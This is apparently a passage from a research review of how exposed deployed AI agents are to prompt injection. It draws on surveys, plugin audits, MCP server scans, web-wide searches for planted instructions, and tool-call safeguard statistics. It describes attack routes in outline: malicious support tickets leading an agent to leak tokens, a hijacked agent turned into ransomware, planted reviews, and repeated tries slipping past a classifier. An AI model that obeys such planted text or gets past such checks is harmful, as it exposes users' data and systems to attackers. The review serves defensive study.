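Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 calls is malicious. A check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls will raise about 40 false alarms for each real attack. A check with a 16.35% false-alarm rate will raise more than 1,600, which is too many for people to read them all.

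Auto mode limits the disruption from a false alarm by telling the agent why it blocked the call and letting it try another way. A person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But a hijacked agent also gets more than one try. If each harmful call had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through about 16% of the time.

At Gusto, a payroll software company, the classifier has blocked at least one call in about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow people down, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were false alarms.

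None of these tests measured the effect of anomaly detection on its own. Anthropic's classifier checks a tool call against rules and the user's request, and the classifier in *SilentCall* learned from labelled examples of safe and dangerous calls. Neither learns how a particular agent normally behaves. Nandy's test included anomaly detection, but only on messages between agents and together with three other defences, so its separate effect is unknown.

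The results count against TrendAI's broader claim that authorised calls raise no alert. Anthropic's classifier often blocked calls that the agent was technically permitted to make, because they didn't fit the user's request. An anomaly detector might catch some of the calls the classifier misses, such as a query that fits a vague request but is new for the agent. But if one call in 10,000 is an attack, the detector could easily flag more unusual legitimate queries than attacks.

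## What surveys of deployed agents have found

Researchers built or chose the agents in most of the published tests, so the results don't show how many agents in everyday use are exposed to the same attacks. The most helpful figures would be the share of deployed agents that treat database content as trusted and the share that have no anomaly detection on their tool calls, but none of the surveys covered below gives either.

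Kaya and colleagues found that 13 of 100 randomly chosen shopping websites had a chatbot that read text written by customers, and the chatbot software gave that text the same label as the operator's own instructions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of almost a million tool calls, found that about 20% came from agents with no apparent safeguard. These are the nearest figures on trust and on tool calls, but neither is very close to what an operator would want to know. The shops' chatbots read web pages, not database records, and Anthropic counted calls instead of agents and didn't separate anomaly detection from other safeguards.

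### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index is an academic project that records what companies publish about their agents. Its latest edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers screened 95 candidates and kept 12 chat assistants, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms for business agents. For each one, they filled in 45 fields using public documents and emails with the developer. They didn't test any of the agents.

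| Public documentation | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
| Outside testing documented | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only rate-limit notices | 12 |

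The seven agents with documented defences against prompt injection did not necessarily have published tests of those defences. Since 25 agents had no internal safety results, at most five could have had prompt injection results from their developers. Some developers have since published more. Anthropic, for example, has published tests of probes and a tool-call classifier.

The monitoring counts are only loosely related to anomaly detection. A detailed record lets a user see afterwards which tool calls an agent made, but it need not flag unusual ones. For many of the business platforms, Staufer's group couldn't tell from public documents whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

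Those 13 platforms are the closest in the index to an agent that handles support tickets. Eight produce agents that work through CRM connectors and update records, and the AI Agent Index website reports that 12 support MCP. Six can start a job when an email arrives or a database changes and finish it without human involvement, much like the agent that TrendAI turned into ransomware. HubSpot's agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically can run without it.

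Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's focus on a company's own databases and tools as a natural sandbox that limits the effect on the outside world. The sandbox may keep a hijacked agent from reaching other systems, but outsiders write some of what goes into a CRM, so the agent can still read an attacker's text.

A blank field in the index doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. A company might keep quiet about its detectors so that attackers can't study them, or it might not have written anything down. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. For business platforms, 66% of the safety fields had no public information, compared with 44% for chat assistants. The index leaves out specialised agents and those that companies build for their own use, so it would not include a software firm's in-house ticket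 agent.

The AI Risk Quadrant, published in the second quarter of 2026, scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) explains that the score combines an agent's attack surface, the damage it could do and its defences. According to the assessment, nearly all the agents had the conditions for one hostile document to take them over. This is a judgement about how the agents are set up, not a measure of how often attacks succeed, and the 11% pass rate depends on where the assessors set the pass mark. Help Net Security calls the assessors independent researchers, but *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* is on the website of Adversa AI, a security firm with an interest in the subject.

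### What people who build agents report

Companies don't publish everything they know about their agents, so another approach is to ask the people who build them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners from July to October 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* and received 306 valid responses. Their main results cover the 86 that described an agent in production or a pilot. They also interviewed 20 teams between April and November.

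Databases were the most common source of data. Of the 29 respondents who seem to have answered that question, 26 (89.7%) had an agent that took in data from a database, 20 (69.0%) had one that retrieved confidential or sensitive data, and 19 (65.5%) had one that took in users' input in real time, so at least 10 of the 29 agents combined confidential or sensitive data with live user input. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the database figure would run from about 73% to 98%.

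The 89.7% figure shows that agents commonly read databases, but not how much they trust what they read. It would include both an agent that reads a price list only the company can edit and one that reads customers' tickets, though the two face very different risks. To measure trust, a survey would have to ask who can write to the database and what the agent is allowed to do after reading it.

The survey has better evidence on autonomy. Among 60 deployed agents, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Pan's group presents this as a deliberate choice of control over autonomy. It limits how much a confused agent can do, but an attack may not need many steps. In the Supabase demonstration, the assistant could have leaked the tokens in three tool calls: one to list the tickets, one to read the tokens and one to write them into a message. If a step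 is roughly one tool call, a five-step limit would have allowed the attack.

The teams interviewed treated security as a secondary concern and mostly relied on restricting what their agents could do. Six teams made their agents read-only, and three ran them in a sandbox or simulated environment. One team put its own software layer between the agent and the live system, and another gave the agent the same permissions as its user. The last team found this hard to enforce because an agent could get around the rules when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. None of these approaches detects unusual tool calls.

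About half of the agents in the survey served a company's own employees, and 40% served outside customers. Pan and colleagues suggest that companies often start with employees because mistakes do less damage and someone is there to correct them. But an agent with only internal users can still read text written by outsiders, such as customers' tickets.

Pan and colleagues recruited their survey respondents largely from events on AI agents and from their own professional networks, and the teams they interviewed were mostly in the Americas. People who attend such events may well be more careful than average, or at least more ambitious. The researchers warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

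*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an October study of software practitioners, found that 52.3% of survey respondents checked the result once the agent had finished and 30.8% reviewed its changes step by step. Checking at the end works fairly well for code, which a developer can discard, but it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent outside the company.

In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents reported paying close attention to permissions, while 25.2% said their attention was limited or had declined. Self-reports like these probably make supervision look better than it is. In Anthropic's test of human approval, most people accepted the dangerous command they saw.

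*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) looked more closely at how people work, but it studied only 17 developers, 12 of them from one technology company. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that were easy to check afterwards. The study can help explain why a developer stops watching an agent, but it can't be used to estimate the share of companies where that happens.

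### Which text website chatbots trust

Kaya and colleagues examined 17 chatbot plugins directly rather than relying on self-reports. They found the plugins on 17,474 sites in an April 2025 snapshot of the public web. Fifteen of the plugins could copy text from a website into the chatbot's input, and none of those separated the site owner's text from text written by visitors, such as reviews.

The plugins then had to label the copied text. Seven presented it as a system message, the most trusted label. Four presented it as the chatbot's earlier words and three as the user's. Only one used the low-trust label meant for tool output. For most of the commercial plugins, the researchers couldn't see the label directly, so they got the chatbot to reveal it and took the majority answer from five attempts.

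The seven plugins that used system messages had a combined total of about 12,900 sites, or 74% of all sites. This probably greatly overstates how many chatbots trust outsiders' text, because it includes sites whose owners never turned on copying and sites with no text from visitors. It also includes chatbots that didn't work. Of 200 sites checked from an earlier snapshot, only 125 had a chatbot that answered.

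The sample of 100 shops deals with most of these problems. All used the most popular plugin, which inserts copied text as a system message, and had working chatbots. Customers could post reviews or comments on 41 of the sites, and 36 of those displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked those 36 chatbots about particular complaints, and 13 gave details from the reviews.

Finding 13 exposed shops out of 100 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 21%. The true share could be higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some refused to discuss customers. They also checked only reviews and comments, although outsiders can add text in other ways, such as guest posts. But the result applies to one plugin in one kind of business, and many of these chatbots have no tools that an attacker would want. The 13 shops had a weakness that an attacker might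 use, but the researchers planted nothing on the live sites, so they did not show that an attack would work.

### Safeguards on tool calls

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of data that outside researchers can't get, a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that its customers' agents had made through its public interface. Claude classified each call from its context. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

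Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on complex ones. In Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users were still paying attention, since they interrupted the agent in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. However, a person has to notice a harmful call to interrupt it, and a database query can finish before anyone reads it.

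The estimate that 20% of calls had no apparent safeguard could be too low or too high. When classifying calls, Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. But a customer might also have safeguards in its own software that Claude couldn't see, such as an anomaly detector.

The share of calls can also differ greatly from the share of agents. If ten companies each run one agent, and the two agents with safeguards make 80% of the calls, then 80% of calls have a safeguard but only 20% of agents do. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls in the sample, partly because coding agents make so many, while customer service made up at most a few percent. The sample also covers only one company's models and may include calls from tests and simulations.

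The low share of irreversible actions is weaker evidence that database agents are safe than it appears. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. In the Supabase demonstration, the call that exposed the tokens added a row to a table. A classifier could easily have rated that call as reversible because someone can delete the row.

### Scans of MCP servers

Other researchers look for flaws in the servers that connect agents to databases and other tools, often starting from public records of software flaws. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 entries in one such record, the CVE list, and confirmed 24 that concerned MCP. Most were critical or high in severity, and most involved command injection, unauthorised file access or remote code execution.

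*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers from the CVE list and security reports from 100 server projects. Some came from a general search of the CVE list, so the result isn't a rate of 45 in 100. Counts like these also rise when more people look for flaws, so they can't show what share of servers is unsafe.

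Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, scanned the public internet for MCP servers four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. Padilla confirmed 640 servers, actively tested 414 of them, and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities. Some servers may have had more than one, so at most about 16% of those tested were vulnerable.

In the study, 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to control who can connect. Servers without OAuth can still restrict access with a password-like key. In the one scan that counted open servers, 106 of 464 (23%) offered tools without asking for any credentials. That is still a lot, although some of them may offer only public information that needs no protection.

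An automated tool gave each possible weakness a confidence score from 0 to 100, and Padilla manually reviewed those that scored at least 70. For critical and high-severity findings, Padilla confirmed on the live server that the flaw could be exploited, without taking real data. These tests are stronger evidence than a suspicious line of code, but their strength varies. Padilla confirmed one SQL injection flaw from a change in the size of the server's replies. For another server, the evidence that it could be made to contact a cloud provider's internal service included a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, but a delay can have other causes.

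These are attacks on servers by someone who connects to them directly. Padilla excluded attacks in which a planted document misleads an agent into misusing a sound server. The scan flagged 22 servers for prompt injection, but it only examined the servers' replies, so it doesn't show that an agent would have obeyed them. A server that correctly returns a malicious ticket may have no flaw, so fixing every bug on Padilla's list would make agents safer in other ways but wouldn't stop them from obeying such a ticket.

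The sample also covers only a small part of the MCP servers in use. An internet search service had counted more than 21,000 public ones in May, and public scans can't reach servers on developers' laptops or inside company networks, where many database agents probably work. Of the 464 servers in the third scan, 193 were unreachable three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign of hasty deployment without security review, though some may only have been down temporarily.

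### Planted instructions on the public web

If attackers were already planting instructions on a large scale, some should appear in public text. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions, then reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

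Most of these instructions would not count as attacks in the usual sense. In the web archive, 80.6% came from the websites' own operators. Across all sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, about 3,000 to identify AI bots, and about 1,500 to manipulate the reputation of a person or thing. Instructions in comments or forum posts are the closest match to a customer planting text in a support ticket, and the archive contained only 220 of them, on 127 pages.

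The researchers also tested whether the instructions worked, using 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages in four formats. The highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models reading plain text. When the format preserved the page's structure, compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Database fields usually hold plain text, so the higher figure may be more relevant, but the models were summarising pages, and a wrong summary is much less serious than a harmful tool call. Because 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions, the trials also provide little evidence about attacks written for a particular agent.

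Google has run a similar search more than once. SecurityWeek reports that Google looked for known patterns in the same web archive and used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false matches. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results and some malicious attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If malicious instructions were as rare as Khodayari's results suggest, they would still be rare after that increase.

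Google and the security company Forcepoint searched separately, and neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. However, Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several domains, which they took as a sign of organised tools.

When Google searched a web archive for known prompt injection phrases, most early matches were harmless text about prompt injection, such as research papers and security articles. Such searches can also miss reworded instructions and false facts, such as a forged refund approval. Google left out social media, and the archive contains no private support tickets or customer records. A company therefore can't use the low rate on public pages to estimate how many of its own tickets contain planted instructions. It could search those tickets itself, but it might also miss unfamiliar wording.

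### Incidents

A planted instruction does no harm unless an agent reads it and acts on it. Staufer and colleagues list known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents they surveyed, including Claude Code, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and ServiceNow's agents. That count combines harm to users with warnings from researchers, so it isn't a count of successful attacks. For example, it includes Perplexity's Comet browser, in which security researchers found several weaknesses in 2025. One of them allowed text on a malicious page to act as a command, which made an attack possible but doesn't show that anyone lost data to one.

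Public reports probably miss some successful attacks. A company has to notice an attack before it can report it, and even then it may keep quiet. Of the 15 chatbot plugins that could copy visitors' text, 13 didn't show the site's owner which text the chatbot had retrieved. If a planted review had changed one of those chatbots' answers, the owner could have read the whole conversation in the plugin's log without finding the cause.
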